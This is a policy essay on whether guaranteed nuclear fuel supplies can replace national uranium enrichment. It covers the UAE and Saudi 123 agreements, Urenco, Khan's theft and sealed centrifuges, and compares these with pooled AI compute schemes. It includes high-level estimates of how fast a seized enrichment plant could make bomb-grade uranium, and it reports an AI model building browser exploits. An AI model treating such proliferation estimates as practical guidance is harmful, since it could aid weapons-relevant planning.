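Supporters of the UAE's terms call them the "gold standard". They usually mean the ban on enrichment and reprocessing together with the Additional Protocol, which the UAE had to bring into force before receiving American exports. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American 123 agreements in force. Only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet this standard, and both partners depend heavily on the United States for their security.

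| Partner | 123 agreement in force | Enrichment at home |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2009 | Banned |
| Taiwan | 2014 | Banned |
| Vietnam | 2014 | No ban, but a stated intention to buy fuel on the market |
| South Korea | 2015 | Possible below 20%, if a joint commission agrees |
| Jordan | None | No commitment |
| Saudi Arabia | Expected in December 2026 | Possible after a joint study |

Jordan had uranium deposits and did not want to sign away a right it held under the NPT. Its talks with the United States stalled, and in 2013 it chose Russia to build two reactors, a project it abandoned in 2018 over the cost. Vietnam gave the United States only a statement that it did not intend to enrich. It cancelled its first nuclear plant in 2016 and revived the plan in 2024. Neither country needed enrichment to secure its fuel supply, but both had little reason to accept a permanent ban because Russia would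 sell reactors without one.

The ban also adds less than it seems to, because every 123 agreement already requires American consent before a partner enriches uranium supplied under it. A full ban extends American control to uranium and equipment from other sources, where governments are least willing to accept it.

South Korea has a better commercial case for enrichment than any of these countries. It runs 26 reactors, exports them, and buys all its enrichment abroad. Its 2015 agreement created the commission, but the United States could still withhold consent. In November 2025 President Trump dropped the long-standing American opposition, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean programme. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the programme will not include American enrichment technology.

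### Saudi Arabia's agreement

Saudi Arabia, which still has no power reactor, once seemed likely to follow the UAE. According to a 2009 Arms Control Association report, it made a preliminary arrangement with the United States in 2008 not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies. It later refused to make this binding, and in 2023 its energy minister said the kingdom planned to develop the entire fuel cycle, including fuel for export.

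The two governments finished signing a thirty-year 123 agreement on 22 July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. The text is public, apart from two confidential side letters. Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", after a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5%, or to as much as 20% after a second study, but the agreement does not oblige the United States to supply the technology.

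Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study rejected such a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. That condition may be in the side letters.

Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol either. A separate safeguards agreement would give IAEA inspectors short-notice access to sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association objects that this would not help inspectors look for undeclared work elsewhere. That gap matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

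The administration plays down the prospect of enrichment. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said a country without a reactor had no near-term reason to enrich, and Menton thinks the study could hardly find a commercial case for it now. If they are right, the agreement postpones the decision. It also gives Saudi Arabia an American-approved route to enrichment, which the UAE does not have.

The agreement had not entered into force by early December 2026, but AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), dated 3 December, predicted that it would later that month. Congress could have stopped it only with enough votes to override a veto. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still obstruct it through legislation and budgets. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains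 no such condition.

Once the agreement is in force, the UAE will have strong grounds to invoke its clause on equal terms.

### Why the UAE was an easy case

The UAE had no centrifuges or enrichment scientists, so it gave up only the option to enrich. Iran would have had to give up an industry it had spent decades and endured sanctions to build.

In exchange for its promise not to enrich, the UAE got a 123 agreement with the United States as well as fuel. It needed the agreement because its Korean reactors relied on American technology, and it had to win over a sceptical Congress. Khan's network had shipped centrifuge parts through Dubai, and Stein (2009) lists lax export controls and ties with Iran among the American concerns. Stein judges that the promise not to enrich was a main reason the agreement would survive them.

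Few fuel buyers could afford protection against a supply cutoff as easily as the UAE. It spent about $20 billion on its Barakah nuclear plant and could sign with six fuel companies at once. It also hosts American and French forces, so it had less reason than most states in a dangerous region to want nuclear weapons.

The UAE's experience shows that a newcomer can run a large nuclear programme entirely on imported fuel, even while its suppliers are in open conflict with one another. This supports relying on the market rather than on an international bank. The UAE announced its policy before the IAEA had a reserve, and although it helped pay for the one in Kazakhstan, none of its fuel contracts depends on that reserve.

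Saudi Arabia is also rich, has close ties to the United States and could buy fuel from the same companies, but it insisted on keeping the option to enrich. Rivalry with Iran helps explain this difference, which access to fuel cannot, and the UAE now faces the same pressure. Iran attacked states across the region in 2026, and in May a drone set fire to a generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Barakah nuclear plant and regional atomic programmes* (2026). If the UAE asks to reopen the ban, a shortage of fuel is unlikely to be the reason.

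## Whether guaranteed fuel can replace national enrichment

Supporters of fuel guarantees had expected a secure supply to count for more than it did in Saudi Arabia. In 2005 ElBaradei said that assured supplies would "remove the incentive and the justification" for national fuel cycles, a phrase that Glaser (2009) quotes in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The reasoning behind this hope has four steps:

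1. States build enrichment plants mainly because they fear losing their fuel supply.
2. A guarantee of fuel would remove that fear.
3. Governments or the IAEA can make such a guarantee credible.
4. States that receive the guarantee will therefore give up enrichment.

The conclusion follows only if the first three claims are true of the same state. A country that enriches for prestige will not stop because its fuel supply is guaranteed, and the countries that would stop may not be the ones that raise proliferation concerns.

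### Why states enrich

Some states have built enrichment plants because they worried about their fuel supply. Glaser notes that Japan and several Western European countries began to develop their own enrichment around 1970 to avoid depending on the United States, then the only supplier to Western customers.

The United States now has a similar worry about Russia, which supplied 26% of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2025, according to the *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The utilities also have friendly suppliers, with France, Britain and the Netherlands providing another 40%. The American government is still paying companies to enrich at home, and its energy secretary has suggested a bigger uranium buffer, as *US nuclear plants face widening uranium supply gap, EIA warns* reported. This makes it harder to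 assure newcomers that they can rely on the market. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, argues that it would be unfair to deny them enrichment when Japan already has it.

Most large users of nuclear power have little need for a guaranteed fuel supply. Glaser estimated that about 80% of the world's nuclear electricity came from countries that had an enrichment plant or a share in Urenco or Eurodif. The only large users without either were South Korea and Ukraine.

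Industrial policy is a separate motive for national enrichment. Rosatom likes to sell reactors together with fuel for their whole lives, according to the Arms Control Association, so a rival exporter such as South Korea has a commercial reason to want its own enrichment. Saudi Arabia's plan to export fuel has a weaker basis, because the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency have described its known uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. A guaranteed fuel supply for their own reactors would not help either country sell fuel abroad.

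Enrichment also brings status. An analyst quoted by the Atlantic Council said that by not ruling out enrichment, Saudi Arabia was signaling to Iran its own ambition to lead the region.

Finally, an enrichment plant shortens the path to a bomb. States that wanted weapons have usually built such plants in secret, but Carlson (2021) points out that a state can also build one openly for civilian purposes and later use it for weapons. Specialists call this capability nuclear latency. Fourteen countries now enrich uranium and nine of them have nuclear weapons, according to an American think tank's figures reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

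Quantitative studies only partly help separate these motives. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, but only ten that have obtained nuclear weapons. Most states with the technology have therefore not obtained nuclear weapons, but the count does not show whether they wanted the option of building them.

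Regressions on yearly data for each country link nuclear latency to national power, military spending and the number of military personnel. This pattern fits the weapons motive better than the fuel motive. But powerful states tend to have more engineers, money and reactors, so a similar pattern could appear even if many of them had enriched uranium for commercial reasons.

In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark studied what states gain from the technology, using event data, which record individual acts of cooperation and conflict between governments. States with openly declared laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants tended to receive more cooperative approaches from the United States. The finding concerns the effects of having such plants, not why states build them, but a government that noticed the pattern would have a reason to open one.

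*Proliferation Persuasion*, a study from George Washington University, argues that states stop just short of building a bomb because they can use the technology to bargain for concessions. If that is right, a state that gives up enrichment in exchange for a fuel guarantee loses its means of bargaining for further concessions.

Fear of losing fuel supplies is a real motive for national enrichment, but seldom the only one. A fuel guarantee is most likely to dissuade a country from enriching uranium if the country has many reactors, no enrichment plant and no wish for a bomb, but few such countries raise proliferation concerns.

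### The fleet at which a national plant pays

Cost could make a fuel guarantee more or less attractive. If enriching uranium at a national plant cost much more than importing fuel, a state with no other motive for enrichment would have good reason to buy its fuel abroad.

Urenco has invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant, which produces about 4.3 million SWU a year, according to Power Magazine. That is about $1,160 per SWU of yearly capacity. A newcomer that built at the same unit cost and repaid the money over twenty years at 8% interest would owe about a tenth of that each year, or $116 per SWU. Assuming another $20 per SWU for electricity, staff and maintenance, the total would be $136.

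Some costs hardly depend on the plant's size, such as developing the centrifuge, licensing the site and guarding it. Call these overheads F dollars a year. If P is the price of imported enrichment and each large reactor needs 137,000 SWU a year, the plant breaks even with a fleet of

N = F / (137,000 × (P − 136))

American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025. New buyers faced a much higher price, which an investor on a Centrus Energy (2025) conference call put at $220. The average is lower, presumably because it includes contracts signed years earlier. The table gives the smallest fleet of 1,000-megawatt reactors that would justify a national plant.

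| Price of imports, per SWU | Overheads of $50 million a year | $100 million | $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108.70 | No fleet is large enough | No fleet is large enough | No fleet is large enough |
| $160 | 16 reactors | 31 reactors | 61 reactors |
| $220 | 5 reactors | 9 reactors | 18 reactors |

The overheads are assumptions, and a newcomer would probably also pay more per machine than Urenco, which has made centrifuges for decades. Even so, the table shows that the economic case for a plant depends heavily on the price. At $220, South Korea, with 26 reactors, could justify a plant on cost alone. The UAE's four large reactors count as 5.6 in this table, and the two that Saudi Arabia plans would count as 2.8.

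South Korea would also have to believe that the price would stay high for twenty years. The Northern Miner's *Breaking the West's uranium enrichment bottleneck* warns that prices could fall if cheap Russian material returned to the market. Before the war in Ukraine, enrichment capacity exceeded demand, and the introduction to Macdonald's *More than We Need* said there was no legitimate economic reason for new plants in South Korea, Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

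A small nuclear programme would lose money by enriching its own uranium, but the loss would be small compared with the cost of the electricity it generates. With overheads of $100 million, a Saudi plant serving only the two planned reactors would produce enrichment at about $397 per SWU. The kingdom would pay about $110 million a year more than if it bought the same enrichment at the 2025 average price, which would add about half a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Using 2009 prices, Glaser calculated that a state paying four times the market price for enrichment would raise the cost of its nuclear electricity by less than 10%. Few states can save money by enriching, but a state that wants a plant for another reason can easily afford the loss.

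### How long a guarantee has to last

Even a state that cares only about keeping its reactors running would need a fuel guarantee to last long enough for it to find an alternative if the guarantee failed. Finding a new supplier might take a year or two, but Glaser estimates that a centrifuge programme takes fifteen to twenty years to get from the first research to a working pilot plant, and found that foreign help shortens this by only a few years.

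The IAEA's bank could fuel one large reactor for four and a half years, which is long enough to find another seller but not to develop centrifuges. A state that gives up enrichment therefore cannot quickly reverse that decision. A cautious government might keep a small enrichment programme as insurance, even while buying all its fuel abroad.

The terms of a guarantee can also make states fear losing the right to enrich. Glaser argues that a state with no interest in weapons may choose to enrich at a loss rather than give up that right for ever. When NTI first described the IAEA's bank in 2006, the bank was to serve only states that had no enrichment plant when they requested fuel. That limit would have let states keep the right while discouraging them from using it. The final rules do not include this condition.

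### Why a guarantor refuses the hardest cases

Few governments would promise fuel to a state that might be building a bomb. The IAEA's bank, the Russian reserve and the British guarantee all exclude states with an open safeguards issue. But those are the states that it matters most to persuade to forgo enrichment, and suspicion about their programs is also one of the most likely reasons for suppliers to cut them off.

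Take a state that expects a 10% chance of a political cut-off during the life of its reactors. Suppose that in four out of five such cases its suppliers would be acting on suspicions about its nuclear programme, and the guarantor would refuse to help for the same reason. The guarantee would then reduce the state's risk from 10% to 8%. A state that everyone trusts might see its risk fall from 1% to almost nothing, but it had little to fear in the first place. (These figures are invented.)

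Even a government with no weapons programme will put little value on the promise of guaranteed fuel if it expects its rivals to accuse it of having one.

The guarantor could supply suspected states anyway. It could limit the risk by sending finished fuel and taking the spent fuel back, as Russia agreed to do at Bushehr, because a state would find it hard to make a bomb from such fuel. But other governments would lose a means of pressure, and Iran's decision to keep enriching suggests that they might get no restraint in return.

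*Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* makes a more modest case for guarantees. It proposes combining long-term supply guarantees with objective criteria for which states may enrich. Guarantees could then be useful even if they persuaded no state to give up enrichment, because states with no interest in the technology would get their fuel, and a state that failed the criteria but insisted on enriching would find it harder to claim a civilian purpose.

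The difficulty is agreeing on the criteria. A rule based on fleet size would probably admit South Korea and exclude Saudi Arabia and Iran, and many governments already believe such distinctions deny their rights under the NPT. The proposal acknowledges that many states without enrichment may be reluctant to make further concessions.

### Automatic release, several guarantors and stocks at home

A guarantor could make its promise firmer by giving up its discretion, for example by agreeing to ship fuel within thirty days of a missed delivery unless the UN Security Council forbade it. No hostile majority on the IAEA Board could then block a request. But the guarantor would also have to keep supplying a state while inspectors investigated it. Under such a rule, Iran could have drawn on the reserve for more than three years after inspectors first saw the centrifuges at Natanz. A permanent member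 of the Council could also protect a friendly state indefinitely by vetoing any order to stop supply.

Several guarantors are safer for a buyer than one if they decide independently. If three such guarantors each refused one request in ten, all three would refuse only one in a thousand. The American, Russian and IAEA reserves already give buyers some of this protection, because a buyer in a dispute with Washington might still get fuel from the Russian reserve at Angarsk. However, a serious suspicion about the buyer could lead all three to refuse at once. If they did not all refuse, the buyer could turn to the guarantor with the loosest conditions, and none of them could enforce strict ones.

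A buyer's supply is most secure when the fuel is kept on its own soil. One large reactor needs about 300 tonnes of LEU for fifteen years, which is enough time to develop centrifuges. At the average prices American utilities paid for uranium and enrichment in 2025, that much LEU would cost around $650 million before conversion and fabrication, far less than the price of the reactor.

A guarantor that had delivered such a stock could no longer withhold it. The 300 tonnes, if stored as UF6, could be enriched into material for about 500 bombs if the state later built or obtained an enrichment plant. Finished fuel assemblies would be much safer, but they would tie the state to one reactor design for fifteen years.

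All of these arrangements make the guarantee more credible by weakening the guarantor's control over the buyer. That trade-off is reasonable when the buyer only wants electricity, but the guarantor cannot always tell whether that is the case.

### Urenco and the Khan theft

Besides fuel, a partner in a shared enrichment company can get a say in its management, part of its profits and some of the prestige, which a fuel guarantee cannot provide.

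Urenco is the most successful example of multinational enrichment. In the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. Urenco operates as a commercial business, but a committee of the three governments supervises it and must agree unanimously on matters such as safeguards and technology transfers. The company has plants in all three countries and another in New Mexico, which a further treaty, signed in Washington in 1992, helped make possible.

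Under the Urenco arrangement, Germany and the Netherlands host large enrichment plants that neither government controls alone. Either would find it hard to make HEU for a bomb without alerting its partners. But the two countries and Britain were already allies when they started, and Britain, the only one that wanted nuclear weapons, already had them. Urenco is therefore good evidence that friendly states can share a plant, but much weaker evidence that states that distrust one another could do so.

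Urenco also suffered the most damaging theft of enrichment technology on record. In 1972 A. Q. Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, where he had access to centrifuge designs. In 1974, at the Almelo plant, he helped translate German documents on a newer machine. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs, knowing which companies made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

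*An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025) cites Khan's theft as a warning to anyone planning a new consortium. Sharing seems to have made the theft worse. The German documents were in the Netherlands because the partners were pooling their work, and Khan saw them because they needed translating. An employee could also steal from a purely national programme, but fewer outsiders would normally see its drawings.

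Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is a strong argument against sharing designs with partners and contractors, but a weaker one against sharing enriched uranium, since he could have learned little about building centrifuges from a cylinder of UF6.

### Sealed centrifuges

Suppliers now try to let customers use centrifuges without learning how they are designed. In a "black box" plant, the supplier delivers and assembles closed machines, and the operator runs them without opening them. Urenco put its centrifuge technology into a separate company in 2003, and Glaser considers even Urenco's older European plants black boxes in many respects. According to Nephew and Clawson, the Americans who work at Urenco's New Mexico plant have no access to the technology.

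The centrifuge's outer casing hides the rotor, bearings and other sensitive parts. The machines need no maintenance, so the operator has no reason to open them. Glaser adds that manufacturing is the hardest part of making a good centrifuge, and that a person could not learn it just by looking inside one.

Other information is harder to hide. An operator could work out how fast the rotors turn, how much uranium each machine holds and how much separative work it does. The operator would also see most of the cascade layout and, with time, learn to run a plant well. This knowledge would help a state developing its own centrifuge, though the state would still have to learn to build the machine.

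The record so far is reassuring but limited. Russia has supplied black-box plants to China, and Urenco's technology has gone to the United States and France. All three already had nuclear weapons, so there was little need to worry about how they would use the plants.

Saudi Arabia would be the first real test if it gets the American-run plant described in Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*. The Arms Control Association says information could leak in several ways, including through the joint study that must come first, requests from the Saudi nuclear regulator and the kingdom's declarations to the IAEA. It also asks what would happen to the plant in a war or if relations with the United States broke down.

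Seizure is the more serious danger, because a sealed machine still enriches uranium. A plant large enough for Saudi Arabia's two planned reactors would have a capacity of about 384,000 SWU a year. Counting only the enrichment work, a state that seized it could make enough HEU for a bomb in under six days from natural uranium, or in two days from the plant's own LEU. In practice, the state would first have to rearrange the cascades or feed the uranium through in batches, and inspectors and expelled American staff would have raised the alarm. It could not replace machines that broke, but it might only need the plant for a short time.

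The supplier could fit a device that disables the centrifuges if the host seizes the plant. The host would then depend on the supplier's goodwill every day, though it asked for a plant to avoid that dependence. A plant that is safe from seizure gives the host little more security than a good fuel contract, although it might still satisfy a wish for status.

### Shares without technology and regional consortia

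A state can also buy a share in a foreign enrichment plant without access to its technology, as Iran did at Eurodif and Kazakhstan did at Angarsk. This is the safest form of sharing, because the partner can neither copy the technology nor seize the plant. Partners at Angarsk also gain very little control, because Russia keeps the majority of the shares.

A consortium can instead divide the steps of fuel production. Nephew and Clawson describe a version in which Iran would convert uranium into UF6 and send it to another country for enrichment. Iran would have an industry and a role in the fuel cycle, but not the centrifuges its leaders have insisted on keeping.

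Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel proposed a Middle Eastern consortium in 2023. In *Beyond Iran* (2025), Mousavian argues that a deal covering only Iran would leave the risk of proliferation elsewhere in the region. He proposes a Persian Gulf consortium as the first of two steps towards a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Iranian officials said that neighbours working in a plant could watch it more closely than international inspectors and would have their own interests at stake, according to The Week's *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2025).

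Nephew and Clawson, who have both studied Iran for years, consider plans for a shared enrichment consortium face-saving steps. They argue that centrifuges in Iran are dangerous whoever operates them, since Iran could expel the foreign staff or even use them as human shields. They would judge any shared plant there as if Iran had already seized it. They also see no fuel shortage in the region that a consortium would solve.

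Nephew and Clawson are more persuasive about seizure. Neighbours could not stop a diversion, though they might well notice it sooner than inspectors could. Mousavian's case is stronger if the centrifuges are in a country that other partners trust. It also addresses a problem that Nephew and Clawson largely leave aside, which is that Iran is unlikely to accept a permanent ban while its rivals acquire the technology.

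The Saudi agreement has made that problem more pressing. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) calls it contradictory to demand zero enrichment in Iran while tolerating it in Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supported using force against Iran's programme, wants Congress to block the Saudi deal because of the precedent it sets. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) warns that Iran will refuse inspections that the United States does not require of Saudi Arabia.

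Glaser's answer to such complaints was to start with existing plants. If the present suppliers placed their own plants under multinational control, they would accept a limit like the one they ask of newcomers, and no additional country would need centrifuges. He admitted that the suppliers had little incentive to do this and found it hard to see how that would change.

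## Pooled AI compute as a guarantee of access

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) revive the bargain behind fuel guarantees, in which a state accepts limits on a dangerous technology in return for secure access to its benefits. In these proposals, the benefit is compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or use of the models themselves. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day.

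Access can replace a national AI programme or help to build one. A state that can rely on a foreign model may decide not to train its own, much as a state with a fuel contract may decide not to enrich uranium. A state that receives chips can use them for training. Many proposals offer both kinds of access, although access to models would keep down the number of countries with frontier models and access to chips would raise it.

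### An agency for AI and an agreement on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest nuclear-style scheme. Its International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access, for example by helping states with skills and computing infrastructure. National rules would apply to training runs above a threshold, usually set at 10^26 operations at the time. Developers would have to notify their government before such a run, protect the weights from theft and submit the model to outside tests. The agency would begin by harmonising these rules and might eventually inspect data centres.

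A second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the standards. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant, just as Article III of the NPT makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. Belfield would introduce it in four steps:

1. A registry records who owns each advanced chip. Reports from six companies would be enough to start it.
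2. Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal.
4. Exporters stop supplying states that stay outside the agency.

The controls would cover fewer than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield expects them to work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations appear so quickly that a state without fresh supplies soon falls behind. A state that was cut off could regain access by complying.

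The agency would not need its own stock of chips, because companies would keep selling them to the states it approved. Those states could also train frontier models under supervision, so they would not have to give up frontier training as the UAE gave up enrichment. Belfield's last institution comes closer to requiring that, because the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in one joint public-private project, which could replace separate national and corporate ones.

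### Chips, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a wider range of arrangements. It divides them into sharing the resources for making AI, access to finished models, and the money that AI earns.

Governments could share compute by building a common pool and granting time on it, or by subsidising what developers buy from cloud companies. Subsidies are easier to adjust and spare the recipient a large investment in hardware. For models, the options include publishing weights openly, subsidising access and charging less in poorer countries. Money could come from taxes, a global fund or a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise to give away part of any exceptionally large profits.

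These options differ in how much independence they give the recipient. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. That comparison can be extended as follows.

| What the state receives | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Could it train a frontier model? | Could the provider take it back? |
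|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Centrifuges | Yes, with enough chips and expertise | Not easily, though it can stop further sales |
| Time in a foreign data centre | Enrichment in a foreign plant | Only if the provider allows it | Yes, at once |
| Use of a model over the internet | Imported electricity | No | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | None | No, but it can adapt the model | No |

Only the use of foreign AI models resembles a fuel guarantee, because it gives a state the benefits of AI without the means to produce it. Dennis and colleagues describe how such access might restrain a state. If leading countries credibly promised to share useful technology and profits, another state might gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by joining a risky race. They also cite models of competition in which sharing technology encourages a state to race, because it brings the state closer to the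 leaders and improves its chance of winning.

A state that depended on a foreign AI model would be more vulnerable to a cutoff than one that imports reactor fuel. A reactor can run for more than a year on the fuel already inside it, while an AI provider can close an account in seconds.

### A joint project of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that countries outside the United States and China build frontier models together. It argues that if these countries instead adopt American or Chinese models, the provider can copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they adopt neither, it warns, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

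Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for guaranteed access to the resulting models, and the licensing terms could reflect what each put in. Most of the work would take place at a few core sites, with some training spread across data centres in different countries. The partnership resembles Urenco more than a fuel bank, since the members would jointly own the means of production. It could replace several national projects, but it would itself be another frontier developer.

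The economic case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many countries share it, although each country's spending on running the model grows with its number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest cluster of chips will cost about $21 billion.

Europe already has part of the hardware. EuroHPC, a joint venture of the European Union and participating states, funds supercomputers and gives researchers and companies time on them. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues listed Jupiter in Germany, with 24,000 AI chips in operation, and Alice Recoque in France, due in 2026. The EU also planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The United States and Britain have national pools for researchers. Governments do not have to forgo frontier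 training in return for access to any of these facilities. Dennis and colleagues point out that the facilities mostly serve rich countries.

The blueprint has two weak points. First, it counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as connected to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies and whom the partnership would have to win back. Second, Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. Buyers of reactor fuel through the IAEA similarly depended on American export licences.

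### How far compute resembles uranium

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments could control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large concentrations of compute are detectable, owners can exclude other users, chips are easy to count and measure, and very few companies make them. How well a pool could work also depends on how long its contents last, how they can be divided, and whether anyone can tell peaceful use from dangerous use.

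**Detectability.** Large data centres are much easier to find than small enrichment plants. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate 100,000 H100s draw about 67 megawatts, some 2,000 times as much as a centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of HEU a year. But individual chips are harder to trace than uranium because they emit no radiation for border guards to detect. Running a copy of a trained model takes so little hardware that inspectors would probably miss it.

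Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre processors at over 90%. Nvidia faces growing competition from TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom develops with Google, but TSMC makes those too. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

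A guarantee of access to compute is harder to trust because chip supply is concentrated, although the same concentration makes export agreements easier to enforce. A state that loses its Russian enriched uranium can turn to France or the IAEA. But the United States controls exports of nearly all the leading chip designs, so a compute pool could hardly restock without US consent.

The IAEA can store LEU in cylinders for decades until a state needs it. Chips lose most of their competitive value within a few years, whether or not anyone uses them, and their idle hours can't be saved for later. An agency that stockpiled chips for an emergency would therefore waste most of what it had paid for. A compute pool would have to stay in use, so a state with an emergency would have to displace other users.

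Computing time can be divided more finely than uranium, into seconds shared among thousands of users. Frontier training is harder to divide because it needs many connected chips for weeks. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If fifty states each received 2,000 of those chips, the same run would take each of them four years. Taking turns on the whole pool would not help, since each state would get one month every four years.

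AI has no measurable boundary between peaceful and dangerous use comparable to the enrichment level of uranium. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an attacker exploit them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model with publicly available weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users.

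Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that released model weights have no obvious nuclear parallel. A bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium, but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the costly training. An agency could therefore control every large cluster and still fail to contain a model trained on one of them.

### How fast a fixed reserve loses its share

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. The stock is already growing at close to that rate. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

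Suppose an agency had bought 100,000 H100s in January 2026 and added nothing. If the world's compute grew 2.5 times a year, the agency's share of it would fall by 60% each year.

| January | World stock, in H100 equivalents | Share held by the reserve | Reserve needed to keep the original share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 million | 0.67% | 100,000 |
| 2027 | 37.5 million | 0.27% | 250,000 |
| 2028 | 94 million | 0.11% | 625,000 |
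| 2029 | 234 million | 0.04% | 1.56 million |

A compute pool of fixed size loses 60% of its share of world AI compute in a year, and 94% in three. To keep its share constant, the agency would have to add one and a half times its existing capacity every year, even if no chip ever failed. World reactor capacity, by comparison, grew by little more than 1% between 2008 and 2024, so a uranium reserve of fixed size would have kept almost all of its share.

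Old chips fall behind even faster at running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Li found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the same year, partly because newer chips are much better suited to the work. If that pace lasted, which Epoch AI does not expect, a fixed reserve's share of this capacity would halve in less than six months.

A falling share matters most to a state that wants to compete at the frontier. A hospital that needs a model to read scans can keep using the same chips, and more efficient software may let it do more with them each year. Pooled compute is therefore better suited to guaranteeing basic services than to helping members keep up with the leading companies.

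### Whether compute is still the bottleneck

Belfield assumed that better models would keep requiring more compute, and accepted that his schemes would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have since improved significantly, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to them. He disclosed that Anthropic, the AI company where he is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

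By the arithmetic above, Jupiter's 24,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about four months if each matched an H100. Europe therefore already owns enough public hardware for a training run of that size, but it lacks the methods needed to produce a frontier model from it. Companies guard those methods as trade secrets, so a pool that shared only chips would not give its members access to them.

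The disclosure also makes the usual threshold less useful. Rules that began at 10^26 operations would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time, but they would now have to lower it and supervise many more developers, or measure something else. Kaplan discusses one alternative, "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He wants to work with other companies on shared measures, but warns that loss doesn't capture what models learn in the later stage, when they practise tasks such as writing code.

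Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for the many experiments that lead to a successful run. They also need it to serve customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than supply. A pool would help most with this shortage, by giving states computing time to run models that others had trained.

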